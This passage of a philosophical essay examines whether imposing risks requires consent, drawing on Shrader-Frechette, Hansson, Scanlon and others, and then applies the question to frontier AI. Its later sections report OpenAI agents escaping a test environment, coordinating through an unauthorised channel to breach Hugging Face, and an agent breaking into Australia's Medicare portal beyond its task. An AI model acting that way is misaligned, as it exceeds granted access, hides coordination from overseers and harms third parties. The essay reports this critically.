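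Ordinary moral judgements support this view in some cases and count against it in others. A man who will die without a new kidney may not take one from a woman who refuses to give it, even if she could live well without it. Yet an ambulance that speeds through a town puts every pedestrian at some risk for the sake of one patient, and hardly anyone thinks each pedestrian should be able to stop it. Harsanyi could explain the difference by saying that the man wants to use another person's body, whereas the ambulance driver doesn't use the pedestrians. Shrader-Frechette could say that the danger to any one pedestrian is tiny and that her consent requirement covers only serious risks.

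A 10 percent chance of death is serious, so the ambulance case doesn't settle what the doctor should do. He would be gambling with the life of the woman who refuses, largely for other people's benefit, even though he wouldn't be using her. He should treat everyone if her refusal is just one preference among a hundred. But if it limits what others may do to her, a larger benefit to the group doesn't remove that limit, and he would need some other justification, such as terms that are fair to her as well.

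## The view that fair terms can replace individual consent

Some philosophers agree with Shrader-Frechette that a benefit to other people isn't enough to justify putting someone at risk, but deny that each person must consent. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson says that everyone has a prima facie right not to have others endanger her health or property. He then asks what could override this right. If only her consent could, we would have to explain how anyone may drive a car, since driving endangers people who haven't consented. Those who think fair terms are enough have to say what makes the terms fair.

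### The veto problem

A man who drives through a town slightly raises every pedestrian's chance of dying. If he needed each pedestrian's consent, any one of them could keep him off the road, and he could forbid them to heat their houses with coal because he breathes the smoke. Hansson says that if everyone used such vetoes, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Flying would also be impossible. Saner (1982) points out in *Imposed Risk Controversies* that a pilot would need permission from everyone living under the route.

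Shrader-Frechette's restriction to serious risks would exempt one careful driver, but she then has to say where serious risks begin. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation. He doubted that a defender of rights could simply name a figure. If stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, no certain harm is too small to count, and it is hard to see why a small probability should be treated differently. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm differs from a slight harm, but he agrees that a theory of rights provides no basis for setting the limit.

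Saner proposes limits anyway, based on a person's yearly chance of death or serious injury from an activity. He would let people stop the activity if that chance is about 1 in 100,000 or more, and would give them no remedy if it is 1 in 10 million or less. At around one in a million, he wants a compromise. In his example, a businessman objects to explosives that a company keeps in a shed near his office. The company has to buy a reinforced concrete box for them, and the businessman pays part of the cost. If nobody can reduce such a risk cheaply, Saner suggests a small payment in advance, with the company still liable for any later accident.

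Limits like these would stop people from vetoing their neighbours' barbecues, but they work badly for risks that add up. A household surrounded by a hundred sources of danger, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing someone in it, faces a total annual risk of about 1 in 100,000. Saner would let the household stop that risk if it came from one factory, but not if it came from a hundred. The risks from traffic and air pollution mostly add up in this way. And if a dam's risk were above the limit, one resident could still stop it even if everyone else in the valley wanted it.

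Another response is that people have consented to ordinary risks without noticing. MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, thinks even driving needs the consent of those it endangers. He admits he doesn't know how they give it, but supposes that "some sort of tacit consent must be at work". This is plausible for drivers, who accept from others the same risk they impose, but much less so for a pedestrian who has never owned a car, since she could refuse only by staying indoors.

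### Patients and neighbours

Hansson has argued that informed consent suits dealings with individuals, such as a surgeon's with her patient, but not decisions about groups. An engineer, unlike a surgeon, often can't say exactly whose consent is needed, because it's unclear whom a project will affect. Hansson mainly objects that informed consent only lets people accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should have helped to shape it. A town that can only accept or refuse an incinerator can't suggest recycling instead. This is a good criticism of a bare right of refusal, but Shrader-Frechette largely avoids it by asking for publicly funded experts and negotiation.

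The Dutch philosopher Lotte Asveld (2006) compares the two settings in more detail in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*. Asveld finds that patients and doctors usually agree about the purpose of a treatment, whereas people often dispute the purpose of a technology. Some opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts in the Netherlands, for example, said that the existing network was good enough and that the new masts served only "addicted consumers". Patients also tend to receive a more uniform description of the risks, because researchers test treatments under controlled conditions. Finally, a patient who visits a doctor has already accepted the basic ideas of medicine, while someone living near a mast has made no such commitment.

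Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a wider debate than medical ones, but that the individual's answer should carry less authority. Her evidence supports the wider debate. She would give the individual less authority because a layperson's judgement of a technology mixes a moral view with a disputed estimate of the danger, and an expert may be better at the estimate. But if values affect the estimates, as she says they do, the experts' conclusions aren't purely technical either. Medicine also lets a patient refuse an operation even if she has misjudged the odds. A better reason to deny an individual a veto over a technology is that her refusal would bind everyone else, whereas a patient's binds only herself. Asveld leaves this difference of scale out of her comparison because others had already discussed it widely.

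### Payment without permission

Nozick considered letting people impose some risks without permission if they paid for them. The payment could go only to those who were harmed, or to everyone put at risk. He saw that paying only the injured would leave many people living in fear, since someone who expects full compensation for a broken arm can still dread having it broken. For this reason he didn't think payment could make every kind of harm permissible.

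Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. In his example, a community forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. Most people depend on driving, so the ban puts him at a disadvantage, and the community should compensate him, perhaps by paying his taxi fares. Nozick limited this duty to activities that are common and important in people's lives, so a company that was refused a licence for a reactor could hardly claim compensation.

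On this approach, compensation replaces consent. In *Teknikbeslut och ofrivilliga risker* ("Technology decisions and involuntary risks"), the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (1997) reads Nozick as able to accept an involuntary risk if the victim is compensated, and Shrader-Frechette as requiring consent as well. Her position is stronger when the harm is death, because no later payment can reach the victim. Payment also fails to solve the problem of the car, since a driver cannot pay every pedestrian any more than ask each one's permission.

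### Hansson's exchange of risks

Hansson answers that drivers and pedestrians can compensate one another without exchanging money. He reaches this answer by correcting simpler rules. He first considers allowing someone to impose a risk if the benefits outweigh it, but rejects this rule because it lets some people profit from endangering others. He next considers requiring that the benefits to the person at risk outweigh the risk. In another paper, *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), he says that ethical reviewers of clinical trials use a standard of this kind, whereas conventional risk analysts add up everyone's risks and benefits. Applied generally, this second rule would stop all traffic, because a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

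He therefore looks at the whole practice instead of the single journey. If everybody may drive, each person bears a risk from the others and gets the same freedom in return. People can also exchange risks of different kinds. Suppose fumes from a factory near your home slightly endanger you, and you don't use the product it makes. A woman far away does use it, and she lives near another factory that endangers its neighbours by making something you use. You and she are exchanging risks and benefits although you have never met.

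This could still leave one class of workers doing all the dangerous jobs and barely better off than they would be outside society, while everyone else lives in comfort. So Hansson adds that a person may be put at risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such a system may also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. For example, if two neighbours each accept the other's fumes in return for being allowed to produce their own, a neighbour with asthma gains less than a healthy one.

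Hansson keeps much of Shrader-Frechette's third requirement. Anyone who wants to expose a person to a risk must justify exposing that person in particular, and showing that the risk is small on average or that the total benefit is large isn't enough. He treats her right as overridden rather than cancelled, so others may still owe her something. But he doesn't require her consent, and he requires compensation only in the broad sense that she must get a fair share of the advantages.

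The rule is much more persuasive for traffic than for a hazardous plant. Almost everyone gains something from living in a modern society, so a company could tell the residents near its plant that they get hospitals, roads and cheap electricity in return. That wouldn't explain why the plant needs to be so dangerous or so close to them. To rule out this defence, Hansson would have to apply his test to each serious danger as well as to the whole system, and ask whether the system could work as well without that danger.

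Another problem is who decides that the system works to someone's advantage. Hansson says that his rule treats each person as "a sovereign individual", but it could allow an official to impose a risk on a woman because the official has concluded that she benefits on balance. She may care less about cheap electricity than the official supposes. Consent protects people against this kind of mistake, so a fair exchange needs at least some procedure in which those at risk can say what the benefits are worth to them.

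### What each person could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers another way of justifying a risk to each person separately. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Nobody has to actually agree. We compare the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection anyone has to the alternatives. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial judge, Scanlon doesn't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a great burden on one.

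The result depends on whether we assess people's objections before or after the outcome is known. If we assess them afterwards, someone killed by a car has a far stronger objection to driving than anyone else has to having to walk. We know in advance that traffic will kill somebody, so on this "ex post" view the future victim can veto driving, just as a single resident could veto a risk by refusing consent. Scanlon originally favoured a view of this kind, and tried to avoid the conclusion by arguing that a principle can permit dangerous activities if people take enough care. He later moved towards judging a principle by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

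Johann Frick defends that "ex ante" view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first will certainly save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die if doctors use it. After the event, each of those deaths is a much stronger objection than a limp. But beforehand, the second vaccine could be the better prospect for every child, and Frick thinks this can justify it to all of them.

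Hansson's own example of a gas leak shows how far the ex ante view can depart from counting deaths. A factory can either send in its only qualified repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 from the repair and 10 from the release. Hansson says that a rational manager might still release the gas, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. If we compare only individual prospects, the repairman has the strongest objection. But few people would be comfortable with a rule that lets about ten neighbours die to spare one man.

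In this case, actual consent can largely remove the complaint that others have sacrificed the repairman, which the other tests can't do. The manager can ask him whether he is willing to go in. If he volunteers, the company still owes him the best available protection and owes his family compensation if he dies. If he refuses, the manager has no time to ask 10,000 neighbours for their consent and must rely on some other principle.

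Contractualists hold that society owes each person a justification, which is close to what Shrader-Frechette means by equal protection. They can also require compensation, because a person has less reason to reject a principle that provides it. But they drop her demand that people actually consent. They also need to know something about people's prospects, and under uncertainty it may be that nobody knows whether a technology improves those prospects. Hansson adds that people respond to risk differently, so a cautious person and a bold one could each reasonably reject what the other accepts.

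### Consent through elections

In a democracy, voters choose representatives, who decide which risks to permit. *Respect for Autonomy and Technological Risks* (Asveld, 2008) describes a vote as consent, for a limited period, to the general course that a group of politicians will take. The politicians couldn't do their work if they had to ask voters again before every decision. Deciding through representatives prevents any one person from vetoing a risk. It suits risks such as those from large cars, which double the chance that an accident with a pedestrian will be fatal. Drivers accept these risks and many other people don't, so asking each person separately would only produce disagreement.

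A vote is a poor substitute for a patient's consent. Zwolinski, in *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, notes that voters rarely choose a single policy and can vote without knowing who the other candidate is. A doctor who asked so little of a patient would not have her consent. Asveld thinks the problem is worse for technology than for schools or social security, because officials treat technological risk as a matter for experts and give less weight to what ordinary people say.

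In an example from Munthe, a company wants to build a chemical plant in your town, which is about to hold an election. You don't want the plant, but you have small children and need affordable childcare. The parties that oppose the plant want to cut childcare, and the parties that support childcare also support the plant. You vote for childcare and get the plant as well. One could say that you consented to the plant, or that the other voters made you choose, as a robber does when he demands your money or your life.

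Munthe thinks the comparison with a robber goes too far, since other people don't coerce you merely by disagreeing with you about both questions. He seems right, but the absence of coercion isn't consent, and the government can learn almost nothing from your vote about whether you accept the danger. A separate referendum on the plant would be better evidence, although the people who voted against the plant still wouldn't have consented.

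Elections also leave out people across the border. Munthe describes Danish politicians who objected to the Swedish nuclear power station at Barsebäck because its danger zone included part of Denmark. They thought the Swedes could take the risk for themselves but had no right to impose it on Danes, who had no vote in Sweden. Finland and other countries on the Baltic raised a similar objection to the bridge between Denmark and Sweden, which threatened to reduce the flow of salt water into the Baltic. Even within a country, the majority can put a danger where few voters live. Nevadans complained that Congress had done this at Yucca Mountain.

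Democratic approval therefore keeps part of Shrader-Frechette's demand for consent, that the public rather than experts should make the final decision. Democratic approval alone doesn't guarantee compensation or equal protection, because a majority can vote to deny both to a minority. Constitutional rights and liability laws can provide them, but those are conditions beyond democratic approval.

### New technologies as social experiments

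Some risks of a new technology appear only when people use it, so the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards its introduction as, in effect, an experiment on society. In "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016), he lists sixteen conditions for such experiments, based on the principles of medical ethics. Several are about limiting mistakes and learning from them. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the effects, expand use gradually, and be able and willing to stop.

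Instead of requiring each individual's informed consent, Van de Poel asks that people receive information, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that participants be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He also asks for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, special protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm.

In 2010, Johannes Jacobs, van de Poel and Patricia Osseweijer applied an earlier, shorter list of such conditions to sunscreens containing tiny particles of titanium dioxide. They concluded that selling them was ethically undesirable, partly because there were alternatives and nobody was continuing to evaluate the effects. They suggested monitoring, regular review and safer design rather than a permanent ban. A single vote or signature wouldn't have led to these changes, because the sellers lacked a way to find out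 about harm and respond to it.

Of the alternatives to individual consent, van de Poel's comes closest to Shrader-Frechette's position. It has versions of all three of her requirements and adds a right to withdraw, which matters because someone who consented at the start may have good reason to object after five years of evidence. This right is the hardest of his conditions to meet. A customer can stop buying a sunscreen, but someone who lives beside a reactor can withdraw only by moving, and no one can withdraw from a change to the atmosphere. If an experiment must stop whenever such a person wants to leave it, that person still has a veto. Compensation for irreversible harm cannot help someone the experiment has killed, so that condition protects people only if the others keep the risk of death very low.

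### Does Shrader-Frechette demand unanimity?

Shrader-Frechette could reply that her critics have misread her, because she asks for negotiation among those affected, not for every person's consent. Much of what she wrote supports this. In *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, she promises a "negotiated (rather than merely expert-based) account" of risk management. Her measure of successful participation does not require every resident to agree, and neither does her fallback, a decision by a democratic body. Her reply about vaccination also allows a person's refusal to be overridden for the safety of others.

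Negotiation can also resolve many refusals before they become vetoes. She imagines a man who campaigns against nuclear power because the law caps compensation at about one percent of the losses from a catastrophe. If the government repealed the cap and guaranteed full compensation, he would no longer have a reason to object. People like him object to the terms rather than the technology, so the number who refuse a bad offer is a poor guide to how many would refuse a good one.

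But her principles are stricter than her procedures. Chapter 12 of *Risk and Rationality* proposes "to aim at obtaining free, informed consent from all potential risk victims". The word "aim" suggests a goal that a government may fall short of, but "all" rules out treating the majority's agreement as everyone's. Her comparison with medicine, where each patient decides for herself, implies the same. So does her claim that those who bear a burden have the right to accept or reject it, unless "those" means the community as a body.

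Suppose a town of a thousand adults negotiates good terms for a waste plant, and 600 of them vote for it. The company has consent if the community can give it as a whole, but if each person must consent, the company lacks the consent of 400 people and may not build. Shrader-Frechette's argument about incompensable harm supports the stricter answer, since each of the 400 could lose her life and her neighbours can't accept that on her behalf. But that answer would make Shrader-Frechette's proposals for negotiation pointless, because in a town of any size somebody will nearly always refuse.

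Her most coherent position would be to make individual consent a prima facie requirement, like her equality principle. The company should try to get everyone's consent, and where it fails it should have to justify going ahead to the people who refused. It could offer to buy their homes at a price that covers the cost of moving, so that they could leave the danger without stopping the plant. Those who stayed against their will would still be entitled to full compensation and the same standard of safety as anyone else. This would bring her close to Hansson, although she would insist on asking people first. She would also have to give up the claim that nobody may impose a serious risk without consent.

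### Munthe's doubt about voluntariness

Munthe thinks that a person's refusal of a risk has no weight in itself. He imagines that the people living at the safest site for a nuclear waste store refuse to have it there, but don't want an unsafe store either. If the government respects their refusal, it may expose them to the greater danger of an unsafe store. He concludes that an absolute ban on involuntary risks can defeat the wishes of the people it is meant to protect. It would also let one inflexible person block any improvement, however large, for everyone else.

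These are good objections to an absolute ban, but they don't show that consent has no moral importance of its own. Munthe relies on a utilitarian argument for that claim. An involuntary risk makes people anxious, and they feel ignored and manipulated if they find out that officials imposed it on them. If the risk stays secret and causes no harm, nobody has a worse experience because of it. Some utilitarians would still object that it went against people's wishes. Munthe leans towards counting only what people experience, and on that view nothing bad has happened.

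Few people would accept this about the contaminated garage in Binghamton, where the director of health concealed information from the public. Even if no driver had ever become ill or discovered the truth, the drivers would still have had reason to say that he had gambled with their health without asking them. Munthe can answer that a government couldn't keep such a policy secret for long, and that people would stop trusting the government. That is a reason for governments to be honest in general, but it doesn't explain how the director wronged the drivers who parked there.

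In practice Munthe is closer to Shrader-Frechette than his theory suggests. He wants politicians to consider whether people accept a risk, and he opposes imposing risks on people for their own good. He also supports negotiation, but only to find out what people think, because he doesn't want its outcome to bind the government. He says a government should be willing to accept somewhat more danger overall to avoid involuntary risks. If a site that people accept would cause eleven deaths and one that people reject would cause ten, the government could choose the first, though presumably not if it would cause fifty.

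Munthe admits that he can't say how much additional danger is worth accepting. Shrader-Frechette would dislike setting any such limit. But if her consent requirement is only prima facie, she needs to explain how strong a reason must be to override a refusal, and neither her account of negotiation nor her reply about vaccination gives a government a way to decide.

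## Whether the public has consented, or could consent, to frontier AI

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account agrees to OpenAI's terms of service, but can't consent for other people, just as a motorist can't accept the risk of driving on a pedestrian's behalf. If one of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, breaks into a company's website, the company hasn't consented to that risk. Nor has a farmer who has never been online, although he would die with everyone else if the researchers who fear a global catastrophe are right. Consent from any of them would require disclosure, understanding, freedom from coercion, and competence, the four elements that Shrader-Frechette takes from medicine.

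### What users agree to

Users have formally given the clearest consent, since they can read the terms and decline them, but hardly anyone reads them. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms demanded a first-born child as payment, and 98 percent missed the clause.

Accepting the terms of service is poor evidence that a user understood them, and her experience with the product is a better guide to whether she understands its risks. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has probably seen it invent a reference or get a sum wrong, and if she keeps using it, she has knowingly accepted that kind of risk. Her consent is less free if her employer requires her to use it. Some users are teenagers, and a doctor usually wouldn't accept a teenager's signature alone as consent to a risky experiment.

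Most adult users have consented to the risk of everyday mistakes about as well as consumers ever do, but their agreement doesn't extend to larger dangers. Terms of service include a warning that an answer may be wrong. They don't include an agreement to accept a chance of catastrophe, and a user would have no authority to accept it for other people.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability, but it meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

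Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that the company's services used. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected its partners' or customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced its role on 21 July.

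Hugging Face's engineers were competent and would have understood a warning better than almost anyone, but they could not accept or refuse the risk because nobody told them about it beforehand. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed an attack it didn't foresee, but it had some relevant information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the wider problem, and the tests resumed. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

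A security firm that tests a bank's defences by attacking them normally gets the bank's written permission first. OpenAI never meant to attack Hugging Face, so it had nobody to ask. A developer can't get advance consent from accidental victims it can't identify, but it can try to contain the danger and, if that fails, tell the victims quickly.

Three outside investigators later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third worked for Redwood Research, another safety group. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents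 had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the extent of the damage and the effectiveness of the safeguards from the investigation. A Hugging Face customer would want to know about both before accepting more such tests, and has to rely on the two companies' own accounts for this information.

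### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's national health insurance system, published Medicare statistics through an online portal. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

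| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents gained access** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| **OpenAI noticed** | 19 July | By 12 August |
| **OpenAI told the victim** | 20 July | 10 September |
| **The public learned of OpenAI's role** | 21 July | Late September |

OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about the breach, and it knew about the breach for at least four of those weeks. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

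On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, so the people at risk depended on the company that had exposed them to tell them about it.

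The delay wasn't entirely OpenAI's fault. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. A government has good reason to keep a weakness secret while repairing it, but the portal had already been offline for three days. Services Australia could speak for itself as the owner of the website, but it had a much weaker claim to decide when patients should find out.

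OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and officials rated the incident "low impact". Shrader-Frechette's consent requirement covers only serious risks, so this breach arguably falls outside it. But nobody knew in advance where the agent would stop, and patients bore whatever risk there was until it did. The breach is better evidence of how badly disclosure can work than of a grave danger to Australians.

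Anyone who puts a website on the internet accepts visits from machines, as a defender of OpenAI might say, but only to the pages they make public. Services Australia had invited people to read its statistics, and the agent went past them to files the agency had kept private.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds that some of the websites involved belong to governments, universities and public agencies, and that OpenAI generally won't name those affected when it needs to protect them. An organisation may have good reasons to want this privacy, but if it also stays silent, the people whose information it holds cannot learn of the risk or object to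 it.

### Can anyone consent to a system that nobody can predict?

Some people doubt that even complete disclosure would be enough for consent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has worked on AI safety for more than a decade. In 2023, in *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he accused AI companies of "running an experiment on 8 billion people" without their consent. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he went further and argued that people can only consent to what they understand, and nobody can understand a system whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict, so no one could run the experiment ethically, however much the companies disclosed.

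He has good reasons for thinking that advanced AI is hard to predict. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the developer of a narrow tool can list its likely errors and test for them. A flight-booking tool, for example, shouldn't book a departure after the date on which the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does original physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he compared a smarter system to a better chess player. He can predict that the player will beat him but not which moves the player will make, because anyone who could predict every move would play equally well.

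The chess example weakens his argument about consent. A beginner who bets $100 on a game against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves, but he understands the bet because he knows he will almost certainly lose his money. To consent to a risk, a person needs to know what might happen to her and roughly how likely it is, but not how it would happen. Patients, for example, agree to anaesthetics without understanding what the drugs do in the brain.

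Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) allows for this kind of knowledge. The paper defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even if we know its goals. Statistical predictions can still do better than chance, according to the paper, though they will perform worst for highly intelligent systems in new situations. Yampolskiy himself believes that humans couldn't control a superintelligence, and his interviewer on The Great Simplification says he puts the chance of extinction above 99 percent. If he is right, developers could explain the danger in one sentence, and people would understand it and refuse to consent.

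Another reply is that volunteers in drug trials regularly agree to take substances whose effects nobody knows. In 2006, doctors at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, the first humans to receive it. Within hours, all six were critically ill. They survived, and hardly anyone concluded that a person can never consent to a first trial of a drug. A volunteer can understand that the researchers don't know what will happen, provided they tell him so.

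Developers could be equally honest about AI. They might state in a consent form that nobody can reliably foresee what the most capable systems will do, and that experts disagree about how dangerous these systems are. They could cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, and add that Yampolskiy's estimate is about twenty times higher. An ordinary adult could understand this but would have trouble deciding which experts to believe, which is why Shrader-Frechette wants the public to have rival assessments as well as the developer's own.

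The comparison with drug trials therefore shows that consent to an unpredictable system is possible. But it offers developers limited support, because a drug trial also limits who can be hurt. Only the volunteers in London took the antibody, and the hospital's neighbours were in no danger. Researchers normally begin with a very small dose, and a volunteer may leave at any time. After the disaster, an expert group recommended that researchers wait between volunteers, so that they could see a bad reaction in the first before dosing the others. A catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people who had not wanted the experiment.

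Children and people with advanced dementia would face the same catastrophe as everyone else, but they are not competent to consent to the risk, however much information they are given. In medicine, representatives decide for them. A parent may enter a child in a trial if the risk is small or the child stands to benefit, but it is doubtful that a parent may accept a 5 percent chance of the child's death in return for a general promise of economic growth.

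### What would refusing consist of?

A patient can prevent an operation by refusing it. A ChatGPT user can refuse by closing her account, which protects her from the chatbot's bad advice but doesn't reduce the chance that OpenAI's next model, or another company's, will cause a disaster.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations an agent might affect should invest more in protecting their websites, since other people may use agents to attack on purpose. This is sensible advice, but stronger defences are a poor way to refuse a risk, especially when the test that creates the risk rewards an agent for getting past them. The people at risk also have to pay for these defences themselves.

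Some Americans have tried to refuse frontier AI by opposing data centres. Their objections usually concern electricity, water and who gets the benefits. Yampolskiy welcomes their help but points out that many other places would want the jobs. A town can avoid the risk of living beside a nuclear reactor by keeping it out. Keeping out a data centre may protect the town's water supply, but the town remains exposed to the AI model because a company can train it elsewhere.

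Whole countries have a similar problem. Even if Australia banned OpenAI from operating there, an agent in an American test could still reach an Australian website. A refusal would work only in the countries where companies build the most capable models, currently mainly the United States and China. Even there, Yampolskiy says, each company believes that rivals would replace it if it stopped alone. He thinks both governments would have to press their companies to stop together. Most of the world's population could therefore refuse only by persuading a foreign government to act.

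In Shrader-Frechette's sense, even people who welcome AI haven't consented to it, because they had no power to refuse. Someone in Kenya who hopes that AI will cure malaria may approve of what the companies are doing, but the companies would have done it whatever she thought.

### The developers' case

Developers can reply that this standard is unrealistic and that the public has accepted AI in the usual way. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Most of them signed up voluntarily and have kept using it despite years of newspaper stories about its dangers. The companies operate openly in democracies whose governments could restrict them. No country asked each citizen before allowing cars or the internet, and few people now think it should have.

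Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also argued in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to experience the benefits and drawbacks and to pass suitable laws. He said this lets society work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low. He would presumably say that the public would have far less chance to object if a secret project released a finished superintelligence.

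This is a strong argument about released products. It partly answers Yampolskiy's complaint, because people learn more about a chatbot by using it than by reading a warning, and can then make better-informed decisions. If the only dangers were wrong answers and bad advice, wide use under ordinary consumer law would probably count as sufficient acceptance.

But the events of 2026 came from models that OpenAI hadn't released. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards. Gradual release can't lead the public to accept a danger that arises before release, because the public has had no chance to try the models and judge them.

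Counting users is also a version of the "revealed preferences" method that Shrader-Frechette criticises. A woman who voted against a nuclear plant still uses electricity, because going without wouldn't close the plant. Similarly, someone who thinks companies should stop building more powerful models may use ChatGPT at work, because refusing would put her at a disadvantage and change nothing. Her use is good evidence that she finds the product helpful.

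The appeal to lawful government is better, because a legislature can refuse on everyone's behalf. Whether this amounts to consent depends on what legislatures have decided.

### Elections and parliaments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In 2025, California required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. One can read such laws as conditional permission, which is the nearest anyone has come to consent by representatives.

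The Australian inquiry shows what a parliament can do when the developer is abroad. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon. Members obtained an apology, a promise to notify victims immediately in future, and OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting of breaches. The government had set up a taskforce, and Information Age says the affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. This accountability is useful, but it came after the fact. The risk came from a test under another country's laws, and Australians don't vote for the legislators who could have restricted it. The Danes who lived near the Swedish reactor at Barsebäck were in the same position.

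American voters choose those legislators, though seldom because of AI, and they face well-funded opponents. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In 2026, Anthropic, another AI developer, gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Shrader-Frechette's condition of roughly equal power would require the public to have comparable resources of its own, so a contest between AI companies does not satisfy it.

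### What the polls say

Opinion polls measure views on AI more directly than elections do. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 80 percent preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which sponsored the poll, wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so it had little reason to seek that result.

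The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unrestricted development of powerful AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn about systems that surpass humans. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should build them until they are proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build them. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes people who want only a delay, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban.

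In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In Australia, a JWS Research survey in August 2026 found that 44 percent saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity, while 28 percent were conflicted and 10 percent unsure. JWS ran the survey before Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach, so the breach can't explain the result.

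Although these sponsors wanted different things and asked different questions, their results all count against the claim that the public has accepted rapid development on the present terms. The results don't show that the public rejects AI. Like Shrader-Frechette's opponent of the nuclear liability cap, the Gallup respondents might agree to better terms.

Even if a future poll found majority support for frontier AI, that wouldn't be informed consent. Respondents answer within minutes, usually without hearing from experts on either side, and the wording of the questions can change the result. Shrader-Frechette makes a similar criticism of surveys about other hazards. A poll is more useful for arguing that the public has not agreed, because a person can reasonably withhold agreement from a plan she doesn't understand.

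### The Statement on Superintelligence

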